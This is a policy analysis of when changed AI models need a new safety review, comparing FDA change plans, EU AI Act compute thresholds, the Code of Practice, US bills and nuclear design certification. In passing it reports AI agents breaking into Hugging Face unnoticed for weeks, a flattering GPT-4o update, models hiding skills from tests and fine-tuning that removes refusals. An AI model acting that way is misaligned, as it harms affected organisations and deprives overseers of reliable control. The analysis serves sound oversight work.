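The FDA can approve some changes to medical software in advance if the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

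FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it covers all the main routes to market for medical devices and explains when a change still needs a new application. An earlier final version, from December 2024, had already widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, according to Baumhardt (2025) in *Small Change*.

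Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two manufacturers' scanners. The company's plan says that it will retrain the software for a third manufacturer's scanner. Before releasing the update, it must test the software on 1,000 scans that were not used in training. The software must detect at least 95% of the strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the healthy patients. The company can release the update without a new application only if the software passes. Adding tumour detection would give the software a new purpose, so the company would have to apply again.

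The manufacturer decides whether a change falls within the plan, but the FDA has already agreed to the plan's limits and tests. The manufacturer therefore has less discretion than a carmaker deciding whether an update affects an approval.

An early example is Caption Guidance, AI software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan. Reliable figures on how many devices now have such plans are hard to find. There is also little evidence of how well the plans prevent harm, because no well-documented failure has tested them as the MAX tested the aircraft rule.

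Small losses can add up when each update is tested only against the version before it. Suppose the plan for the stroke software allowed each update to lower the share of strokes detected by one percentage point. Software that started at 95% could then fall to 87% after eight updates, even though every update had passed. If the company instead compared each version with the original, the software could not fall below 94%.

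This method suits general-purpose AI less well because a plan needs a defined purpose. The manufacturer of the stroke software knows which errors matter and can test for them, but the developer of a frontier model has no such short list. OpenAI's tests did not catch the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so an advance plan built on those tests would have allowed the update.

### What the methods have in common

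| Method | Who classifies the change | Evidence | What has tested it | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates under UN Regulation No. 156 | The manufacturer first, then the authority if the approval is affected | Audited procedures, software records and tests of affected systems | Volkswagen's diesel software, before the regulation existed | No separate part of the weights for each function |
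| EU multi-stage approval | The authority, for each company's stage | The earlier certificate and tests of the new work | Updates to vans that another company has converted | No reliable limits within which others can safely modify a model |
| Changed-product rule and supplemental certificates | The FAA, from the applicant's analysis | Proof that the change and affected areas comply | The Boeing 737 MAX | No map of how the parts interact |
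| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has approved | The tests set out in the plan | No well-documented failure yet | Too many purposes to test |

All of these methods classify a change mainly by its effect. Changing a few lines of braking software can require an extension, while installing a new music player may not. But engineers usually have to predict the effect before they know which tests to run, and with AI they often cannot predict it. A developer may have to run a wide range of tests before it can tell whether a change was minor. Classification would then save less work than it does for cars.

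Advance approval works best for changes that a company makes repeatedly and can measure the same way each time, such as retraining software to work with another scanner. Giving a coding agent access to a new kind of system is harder to approve in advance, because the possible mistakes depend on what that system controls.

Accumulated changes should be easier to measure in AI than in aircraft in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of the original weights and, years later, run the same new test on the original and current models within hours. Boeing could not cheaply compare a MAX with a factory-fresh 737 from 1967. Testing both models would reveal gradual changes that were too small to notice between successive versions, but only in the behaviour that someone chose to test.

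An authority can hold a modifier responsible only if it knows who the modifier is. An ambulance builder needs approval before selling its vehicles, and an aircraft has a registered owner and maintenance records. Someone who alters an open-weight model can pass it on under another name, so an authority may find a dangerous version without identifying who made it.

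## Which changes to an AI model should require a new review, and from whom?

Lawmakers and companies have written recertification triggers, which are tests for deciding which changes to a model call for a new review. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires approval for a frontier model, so these tests mostly determine who must document a model or when a developer must reassess its risks. An authority that did approve models would need similar tests.

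The tests often give different results for the same change. To compare them, suppose that the developer in the earlier examples used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model, and that fine-tuning for the hospital group took 3 × 10^21 FLOP, one hundred-thousandth as much. If the model has 500 billion parameters, that is enough compute to fine-tune it on about a billion tokens of hospital records.

### Europe's one-third rule

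The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it does not specify when a company that alters someone else's model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify this and set different rules for the original developer and for everyone else.

For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. Under this rule, the developer could retrain the model heavily without creating a new one. It must still keep the model's documents up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing and reducing the risks.

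Another company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, about 33,000 times the compute the hospital used for fine-tuning. The hospital would have to fine-tune the same model on about 33 trillion tokens to reach it.

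If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. The hospital's fine-tuning would still be about 1,100 times too small. But the threshold is 30 times lower for a modifier that doesn't know the figure than for one that does, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can create extra duties for its customers.

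The European Commission chose a relative compute threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to reach the threshold would change the risks. It accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today. Its answers to common questions present the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

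A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model.

If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100 when it works out the total for a model with systemic risk. It doesn't have to count the compute for safety tests, or for training a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Compute estimates can be off by 30%, so the line in the example could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26. If two companies modified the model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, they would together pass the line, though neither would alone.

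The rule is a sensible way to decide who must write the documentation, because the hospital should not have to document a model it did not train. But the rule is a poor guide to whether the earlier safety findings still hold, since far smaller fine-tunings have made models hostile or weakened their refusals.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service. If the developer kept control of the hospital's version, the fine-tuning might count as the developer's work and fall under its continuing duties. If the hospital had downloaded the weights and trained them itself, apparently nobody would have a provider's duty to assess that change.

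The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission can revise them, though it probably did not do so in 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it quotes the same compute figure as the 2025 text and mentions no change to the one-third rule. The 2025 text is dated 18 July, so at least one of the 2026 dates may be a mistake.

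### Triggers in the EU Code of Practice

Developers that signed the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) have accepted more detailed triggers. Under Measure 1.2, each developer sets points at which it will run quick tests, many of them automated. It can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing the model uses to answer, or what the model can access. The developer chooses the values and must justify them. One company might test every month, and another after every 10% increase in training compute.

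A full risk assessment is necessary before the model goes on the market. The developer must repeat it, and update its report to the EU's AI Office, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- a condition that the developer had itself listed as one that would defeat its case has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time;
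- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

In the first example, Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its own conclusion would no longer hold, whereas a medical device's change plan lists permitted changes. A developer might write that its case depends on filters stopping 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. If a later test found that the filters stopped only 97%, it would be hard to argue that nothing important had changed.

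The mention of similar models also matters because an incident can bear on models that weren't involved in it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers with comparable models had grounds to review their own assessments.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. If something else triggers the assessment, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will be out within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

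The developer carries out the review, normally with help from independent evaluators, and gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer that launched a new version every two months would therefore spend almost half the year evaluating models, although it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

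The "similarly safe or safer" category reduces this work. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, usually one that has already had a full assessment. For each risk, the developer must expect no materially different way for harm to happen. The new model must not score higher on quick tests of relevant abilities, except for minor increases that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference, for instance in behaviour or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer can skip the outside evaluation. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

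This is a reasonable way to treat a smaller or slightly faster version of a known model, but it depends on knowing how the two differ. Quick tests of ability would not have caught OpenAI's flattering update, and nobody would have listed the flattery as a difference before noticing it. A model that qualifies can apparently become the reference for a later one, so several minor increases could add up.

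### High-risk systems and planned changes

The AI Act has a separate test, which does not depend on compute, for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

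*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this test to several invented cases. The paper comes from a project by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff later use the system to choose employees for promotion, give it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification if the original assessment had not anticipated them.

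Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. Lowering the score changes who gets an interview without altering any code or training data. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which could significantly change the system's accuracy.

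Whether such a change needs a new assessment depends partly on what the provider planned for. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. A vendor could plan to replace the underlying model every six months and specify tests that each replacement must pass. A plan that allowed "any newer model" without tests would save the vendor work but give the retailer's applicants no protection.

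Another of Schnurr's cases shows how changing one system can cause harm in another that nobody has changed. A hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses that estimate to suggest an anaesthetic dose. System C monitors patients after surgery and uses A's estimate to set its alarms, while System D helps allocate beds. A's maker then retrains A on more recent patients, as its change plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people.

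But B and C were tested with the old risk scores. If the update moved 80 of every 1,000 patients into a lower risk class, C would set looser alarms for them and could miss more emergencies, even though A had improved. It may be that none of the four systems has had a substantial modification by itself. The hospital is the only organisation that can easily test them together, so A's maker should tell it about the update in advance.

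General-purpose systems have no original high-risk assessment to compare a change with. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even if it doesn't alter the model. The outcome is less clear when staff with a general assistant start using it to summarise and compare CVs. An agent with access to company files might even start doing this without anyone deciding that it should.

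Draft guidance from May 2026 would put more responsibility on the original provider. According to Mayer Brown, a system would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. Many providers would presumably then exclude those uses in their terms. A customer that ignored the exclusion could become responsible for the new purpose, but an authority would have to find out how the customer's staff were using the system.

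The Act has another trigger for systems already in use when its high-risk rules start to apply, a date that the 2026 amendments postponed. These systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. This spares owners from reassessing old systems, but it also gives them a reason to put off major safety improvements.

### Two meanings in the FRONTIER Act

In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a frontier model that is new or "includes a substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature.

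But the bill also uses "substantial modification" in its rule for counting training compute towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Here the phrase must mean further training, because releasing weights takes no training compute.

The difference could decide whether a developer has to report. Suppose the developer spends another 2 × 10^25 operations retraining the model behind its chatbot, then offers it to the same users on the same website. The extra training counts towards the compute total, but the developer has not changed how it deploys the model, so it could argue that it owes no new report. The answer might then depend on whether the retrained model is "new", a word the bill does not define.

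A court could probably reconcile the two passages. The definition applies to changes to a frontier model, while the counting rule applies to changes to a "preceding foundation model", which may not have reached the frontier. A court might therefore give the phrase its ordinary meaning in the counting rule, or it might read the word "other" as a sign that fine-tuning is itself a substantial modification. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing "further training" in the counting rule and extending the reporting trigger to any change that could materially raise catastrophic risk.

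The definition is also partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. The bill leaves officials to set criteria within 180 days of its becoming law, and large developers would have to explain in their published frameworks how they identify such changes.

For very large developers, the independent verifier would also have to report within seven days of concluding that new information, new abilities or "material changes" to a model had invalidated its earlier finding. This duty would cover retraining as well as deployment. The government's power to order an extra assessment would be broader still, applying after a substantial modification to a developer's "model, system, or operations".

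The hospital group would probably not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations to train a model. If the government issued an emergency order against the original model, though, the order would normally extend to fine-tuned and merged versions, and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It might not bind a stranger who had downloaded and altered the weights independently.

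### California and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar reporting duty but avoids the clash of definitions. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define that phrase, or the phrase "material modifications", which it uses for counting compute. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report, so two companies could make the same change and only one might have to report it.

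Developers have tried several triggers of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used almost the same examples as the FRONTIER Act. It covered changes such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant features, if they meant OpenAI's earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. It also covered small updates that proved unexpectedly capable.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Under its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

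Under a fourfold rule, the developer in the example could triple its effective compute without that increase triggering a full assessment. The time limit is a useful backstop because it catches many small improvements that never add up to a large training run. Both companies have since revised their policies. A regulator could not rely on a trigger that the company can change whenever it wants.

### Four changes, five tests

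The table shows how the legal tests and the Code of Practice apply to four changes: the hospital's fine-tuning, new tools for the coding agent, weaker filters on the public chatbot, and publication of the original weights.

| Test | Hospital fine-tuning | New tools | Weaker filters | Weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | No, 33,000 times too small | No | No | No |
| Code of Practice | Probably not for one hospital | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, if the change is material | Almost certainly |
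| AI Act test for high-risk systems | Possibly, if the new purpose is high-risk | Only if the agent has a high-risk purpose | Only if the chatbot has a high-risk purpose | Not by itself |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Not for the hospital, but probably for the developer when it first offers fine-tuning | Yes, if the developer adds a significant feature | Unclear | Yes, if it makes a new risk assessment necessary |
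| SB 53 | Probably not | Depends on the developer's criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria | Probably, under most developers' criteria |

Weaker filters show most clearly the problem with using training compute to decide when a model needs a new review. Suppose people send the chatbot 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and its filters stop 99% of them. If the developer relaxes the filters so that they stop only 90%, the number that get through rises from 10 to 100, even though the developer has used no training compute and has not changed the weights.

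New tools raise a different problem because someone other than the developer may add them. If the software company gives its coding agent access to a payment system, the Code of Practice does not bind the company. The developer must consider the change only if it learns that customers are using the model in a materially different way. One customer's new connection would seldom count as such a difference, even if it was dangerous for that customer.

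### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | What it misses | What causes false alarms | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small fine-tunings, new tools and weaker filters | Long training that adds little risk | The developer, or an auditor with its computing records |
| Measured capability | Skills that nobody tests, or that the model hides | Better testing methods, or chance | Evaluators who can switch the safeguards off |
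| Behaviour | Faults on subjects outside the tests | Small differences in wording, or chance | Anyone with an account, for the public version |
| Safeguards | Faults in the weights behind a working filter | Routine filter adjustments | The developer, and outsiders who try to get past them |
| Access | A more dangerous use of the same tools | Harmless new connections | The organisation that runs the system |
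| Elapsed time | Anything that happens between review dates | Models that have not changed | Anyone |
| Incidents | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Accidents that the model did not cause | The developer, its customers and investigators |

Behaviour tests would raise many false alarms if an authority set them too tightly. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, with some random variation in its answers, will refuse an average of 980 in a test of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02), or about 4.4. If any fall in the number of refusals required a full review, nearly half of all harmless updates would need one.

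The authority could instead require a review only when refusals fell by at least 15 between two tests. A harmless update would then fail less than 1% of the time. But if the authority ran 100 independent tests of this kind on every update, more than half of the harmless updates would fail at least one. After a first failure, the authority could sensibly repeat that test with more questions before starting a full review.

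Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier research in which small changes in sentence form made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Testers therefore need to use the same questions before and after an update, as well as a varied set that the developer has not seen.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what an authority wants to know about severe dangers, but they need skilled testers, long test runs and access to the model without its filters. A trigger tied to a capability score could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned.

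Elapsed time is a crude trigger for a new review. An authority that reviewed models every six months could have missed all three 2026 versions of Fable. But regular reviews also catch changes outside the model. Users may develop better tools or find new ways past the safeguards without any update from the developer, and a trigger tied to updates would miss those changes.

Incidents are the most direct evidence that an approval was wrong, but they come late. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's agents were active for weeks before its leaders understood what was happening, so even a strict deadline would not have produced an early report.

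### A statistical certificate

Most of the legal tests require someone to decide what is "material" or "substantial". Levy and Perl instead propose a numerical limit, modelled on aviation. An authority first sets δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of input variation the system must handle.

A tester then picks sample inputs and varies each one at random within ε. For every variation, the tester records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer, and uses these scores to estimate how often a variation would cause an error. The tester combines the estimates for many inputs into an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

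If the developer materially updates the system, the tester repeats the procedure with the same δ and ε. A change in the operating conditions also requires recertification. The tester doesn't need access to the weights, so an outside body could run the test. Because every version must meet the same limit, the system cannot gradually decline through a series of updates that each look acceptable. Someone must still decide which updates are material, unless it is practical to run the test on every update.

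Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system that uses cameras to detect pedestrians. They borrow a limit of one failure per billion hours from aviation and divide it among three causes: glare, a scratched or blocked lens, and random noise in the sensor. The combined risk must satisfy:

P ≈ Σ ω_i × P(failure | ε_i) ≤ δ

Here ω_i is how often the system meets condition i, and P(failure | ε_i) is the chance of failure in that condition. A scratched lens may cause many failures but occur rarely, whereas sensor noise is always present. The example is illustrative and includes no test results from a real braking system.

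The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can be from the true value. To show with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion, it needs about ln(100) / (2 × 10^-18), or 2.3 × 10^18, sample inputs, even if the measured rate is zero. At a million inputs a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures instead would take 4.6 billion trials with no failures, which might be feasible in a simulator. The authority would also have to convert failures per input into failures per hour.

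General-purpose models raise further problems. The method assumes that the confidence scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, but the scores of language models given text with random typing errors often do not. In one comparison the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε. Nobody could define ε for everything people might ask a public chatbot, and Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

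A simpler version could work for the hospital's dose checker, because its task is narrow and pharmacists can identify wrong answers. The hospital would need to test about 4,600 randomly chosen cases and find no errors to show with 99% confidence that fewer than one check in 1,000 is wrong. It could repeat the test after each update. The test wouldn't measure the model's behaviour on other subjects.

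### Quick tests for every change, full reviews for a few

No single trigger is enough, but they have different weaknesses and can be used together. The developer could record every change to the weights, filters and standing instructions, and run a fixed set of automated tests each time. It should compare the results with those of the version that last had a full review, not just the previous update's. Most changes would need nothing more.

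Some changes deserve a full review before they take effect, whatever the automated tests find. Releasing weights is the clearest case, because the developer cannot undo it. The same applies to removing a safeguard that the last review relied on, letting customers fine-tune a model for the first time, and giving an agent access to a new kind of critical system. A large rise in a dangerous ability should also lead to a full review, even if the developer made no change that looked important. So should a serious incident, although the developer may need to restrict the model before investigating.

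The organisation that controls a change should normally have to test it. The developer should test changes to the original weights and filters, with outside evaluators carrying out the full reviews and an authority able to repeat a sample of the tests. The software company should be responsible for the tools it gives its coding agent, since the developer may not know about them.

Fine-tuning a model should carry some duties, but fewer than a provider's full duties. If the developer hosts the altered model, it can run the automated tests on every customer's version, including questions on subjects unrelated to the customer's data. If 10,000 customers fine-tune the model in a year and 2% of their versions fail, people would have to examine 200 versions, which is manageable. The hospital would still test the dose checks itself, because the developer does not have access to the hospital's patients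 or clinical guidelines.

If the hospital downloads the weights, it should run the developer's tests or pay someone else to. An authority can enforce this on a hospital, but not on anonymous people who alter the model at home. The review before a weight release therefore has to cover the modifications such people could afford, starting with cheap fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

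## How would model certification and deployment licences work together?

If one team reviews a model in full and a hospital or software company then tests what it has added, the authority has to decide how much the later check can rely on the first review. US nuclear law has more exact rules on this than the layered permissions for driverless vans. Under its regulations in 10 CFR Part 52, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a reactor design once for the whole country, but each power station that uses the design needs its own licence.

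### One reactor design, many sites

The NRC certifies a standard reactor design by issuing a rule, which is valid for 40 years according to eCFR's *Duration of certification*. A company can separately obtain an early site permit, which covers whether a location is suitable. A combined licence then lets the company build a plant there and operate it once the finished plant has passed a list of inspections and tests.

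Under eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, an applicant for a combined licence refers to the certified safety report instead of submitting the design evidence again. It must show that the site falls within the limits the design assumes, for instance that earthquakes there are unlikely to exceed the maximum strength assumed. The applicant must also show that the rest of the plant connects properly with the certified part, and update the risk estimate for local conditions and any design changes.

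eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications* requires the NRC to treat design questions settled during certification as resolved when it licenses a plant. The NRC can change a certified design only through a new rule, after public comment, and only for one of seven reasons, such as correcting a material error or adequately protecting the public. The change applies to every plant that uses the design, unless an earlier exemption or order has made it irrelevant there. The NRC can order a change to the certified design at a single plant only in special circumstances, and it must consider whether making that plant different would reduce safety.

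### Design changes at Vogtle

Two reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia were the first to go through the whole process. They use the AP1000, a Westinghouse design that the NRC first certified in 2006, according to NEI Magazine. The NRC issued the site permit in August 2009 and the combined licences for Units 3 and 4 on 10 February 2012. Southern Nuclear, the licensee, reported on 29 July 2022 that Unit 3 had passed all its checks, and the NRC cleared it to load fuel five days later. The NRC cleared Unit 4 on 28 July 2023, eight days after Southern Nuclear's report on that unit.

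The certified design changed a great deal. The *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) states that by August 2023 the NRC had dealt with 195 requests to amend the Vogtle licences, 104 of which also needed an exemption from the certified design. One cause was that designers and customers had started collecting changes before the NRC approved the design. According to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*, they put off any change that would not alter the safety findings until they had the licence, which created a large backlog.

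Some of the requests had little to do with safety. One test specified nitrogen, and Southern Nuclear needed an amendment and an exemption to use compressed air, which worked just as well. Even edits to a bibliography could require an amendment, because the certificate protected the entire document that contained it. Amendment reviews took an average of 164 days in 2013 and 250 days in 2016, before managers set targets that shortened them. Southern Nuclear also used amendments to merge or delete checks, which reduced the number of checks for Unit 3 from 875 to 398.

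Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC's work did not unnecessarily delay construction. They were NRC officials judging their own agency, but the NRC did usually approve amendments by the date Southern Nuclear had requested. The project's first reactor, Unit 3, was originally due to come online in 2016, according to Reuters Events, but did not enter commercial operation until July 2023.

The second reactor was easier to oversee. NRC inspectors spent about 34,400 hours on direct inspection of Unit 3 and 19,100 on Unit 4, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report* (2024). Nist and Lopez-Santiago attribute most of the reduction to experience with Unit 3, and Unit 4 also needed less rework.

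Later plants would benefit from those lessons only if the NRC added them to the certificate. On 14 October 2026 the NRC announced that it had renewed the AP1000 certificate until 2066 with the relevant changes from Vogtle included, so future applicants would not need to have them approved again (*NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026)). But it withdrew the renewal on 4 December after receiving an adverse comment on a companion proposal (EconoTimes, *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*). The existing certificate runs to 2046, but it does not include the lessons from the only two reactors to have completed the process.

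### A certificate with limits

Parts of an AI counterpart have been proposed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests of a potentially high-risk frontier model and its safeguards to decide whether to authorise its deployment. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Salvador's deployment card would state where and how a developer may release a model, and Saparning's score would rate each deployment separately.

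The scheme below is an illustration that combines these ideas the way Part 52 combines designs and sites. Its rules for joining the layers and all its figures are invented.

The developer would apply for the model certificate, which would have six main entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Digital fingerprints of the weights and of any fallback model |
| Test results | Success at hacking in runs of up to 48 hours, with the filters on and off |
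| Permitted uses | Conversation, drafting, and coding in a closed workspace for up to eight hours at a time |
| Required safeguards | Filters that stop at least 99% of a fixed set of requests about biological weapons |
| Conditions for deployers | Keep logs for 90 days and name a person who can stop the system |
| Grounds for reopening | A severe incident, or filters that stop less than 99% of the test requests |

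The list of permitted uses has to specify tools and running time as well as purposes, because "software development" alone would cover both an agent that suggests a line of code and one that runs a company's servers all weekend.

An organisation that wanted to use the model would compare its plans with the limits in the certificate. If the plans stayed within every limit, it would send the authority a notice with the certificate number, the purpose and a contact, and could start the same day. A use within the limits that could affect many people outside the organisation, such as an agent that writes to a company's customers, would get a short check that the required safeguards were working. The organisation would need a deployment licence if it went outside a limit, altered the weights or worked in a high-risk field such as medicine. If that field had its own regulator, the regulator would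 issue the licence.

The experience at Vogtle suggests that the certificate should specify the results that matter for safety, such as the share of dangerous requests that the filters must stop, and let the developer record other changes without asking permission. If it specified the exact wording of the model's standing instructions, the developer would need permission to correct a spelling mistake. The triggers for a new review described above would still apply, so a developer could not use this freedom to weaken a safeguard.

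### How the two safety cases join

The developer and the hospital would each write a safety case. The developer would make claims about the model that hold only under stated conditions. The hospital would argue that its system is safe on its wards, and could use the developer's claims if it showed that those conditions held there. Showing this is the same step as showing that a reactor site falls within the design's limits.

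Suppose the filters on dangerous biology keep blocking doctors' questions about infections and poisons, so the hospital asks the developer to switch them off. The developer's claim that the product refuses to help with biological weapons depended on those filters, so the hospital can no longer rely on that claim. It would need a different argument, perhaps that only identified staff can log in and that someone reviews the logs. The developer's findings about how well the model reads a drug chart could still apply.

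Some of the evidence in the documents cannot simply be combined. In the earlier example, the model got two of 2,000 dose checks wrong each day, and doctors who caught 95% of the errors missed about 37 a year. But the hospital may have measured the 95% using obvious mistakes, such as a dose 100 times too high. If the model's real mistakes look more plausible and doctors catch only 60% of them, they will miss 0.8 a day, or 292 a year. The original estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of eight even if both figures behind it were correct. To avoid this, the hospital needs to test its doctors on errors this model has made, and the developer should supply them.

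The developer would also give licence applicants its test results and a list of known faults. It could share the details of biological and hacking tests only with the authority, in which case deployers would see just the conclusion and the conditions attached. Deployers would report incidents, failed tests and uses not anticipated in the certificate to the developer.

An NRC rule finalised in October 2026 offers a useful format for reusing evidence. Applicants for commercial reactors can use analyses and test data from Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration reactors, but must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026)). A hospital applying for a deployment licence could likewise submit the model's test results with a short statement of differences, such as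 altered weights, patients instead of general users, and access to medical records.

### When one incident reopens the certificate

Suppose a hospital's model confuses micrograms with milligrams and a patient receives too much of a drug. The hospital would stop using the model for that task and report the incident, citing the model's certificate number. The developer would then try to reproduce the mistake on the original model. If only the hospital's fine-tuned version made the mistake, the authority would reopen the hospital's licence. If the original model also made it, the authority would reopen the certificate and warn every organisation that uses the model to handle doses.

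After an incident, investigators may not be able to tell at first whether other deployments of the model share the fault. If the incident is severe, the authority could assume they do until the developer shows otherwise, and temporarily restrict the affected function everywhere without switching off the whole model. If a dose check failed at one hospital, for example, other hospitals would stop using the model for dose checks that day but could still use it to draft letters.

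Pooling reports would reveal faults that a single deployer would hardly notice. If the model makes a particular mistake once in a million dose checks, a hospital that runs 2,000 checks a day will see it about once every 500 days and may put it down to chance. A hundred such hospitals would together see it about every five days. Carpenter and Ezell's warning about comparing altered models applies here, so each hospital should state in its reports whether it runs the certified weights or its own version.

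The nuclear rule on settled questions would be too rigid for frontier AI. Under that rule, the applicant does not have to submit the design evidence again, and the regulator may not freely reopen the design. An AI authority could keep the first part, which would help hospitals because they could not repeat the model tests. But it should be able to question an old finding whenever it has new evidence, without first making a new rule, because tests of frontier models are much less reliable than tests of pumps and valves.

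That freedom would make certificates less dependable. The authority could soften the effect by explaining its decision in writing and by giving deployers time to adapt when a limit changes for non-urgent reasons.

### The cost of reusing a review

Suppose a model review takes 2,000 staff-days, checking a deployment takes 5, and there are 1,000 deployments. If the authority reviews the model once, the total is:

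2,000 + (1,000 × 5) = 7,000 staff-days

If it repeats the model review for each deployment, the total is:

1,000 × (2,000 + 5) = 2,005,000 staff-days

At 200 working days a year, 35 people could do the work in a year under the shared review, while the repeated reviews would need about 10,000. The second figure is extreme, since no sensible authority would repeat every test. But even if the authority repeated only a tenth of the model review for each deployment, the total would be 205,000 staff-days.

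The saving depends on most deployments fitting within the certificate. If 200 of the 1,000 needed an exception, and each exception took 50 staff-days to examine, they would add 10,000 staff-days, more than all the other work together. This problem arose at Vogtle, where two reactors had more than 100 exemptions from the certified design. If many applicants asked for the same exception, the authority should test it once and add it to the certificate, as the NRC tried to do for the AP1000.

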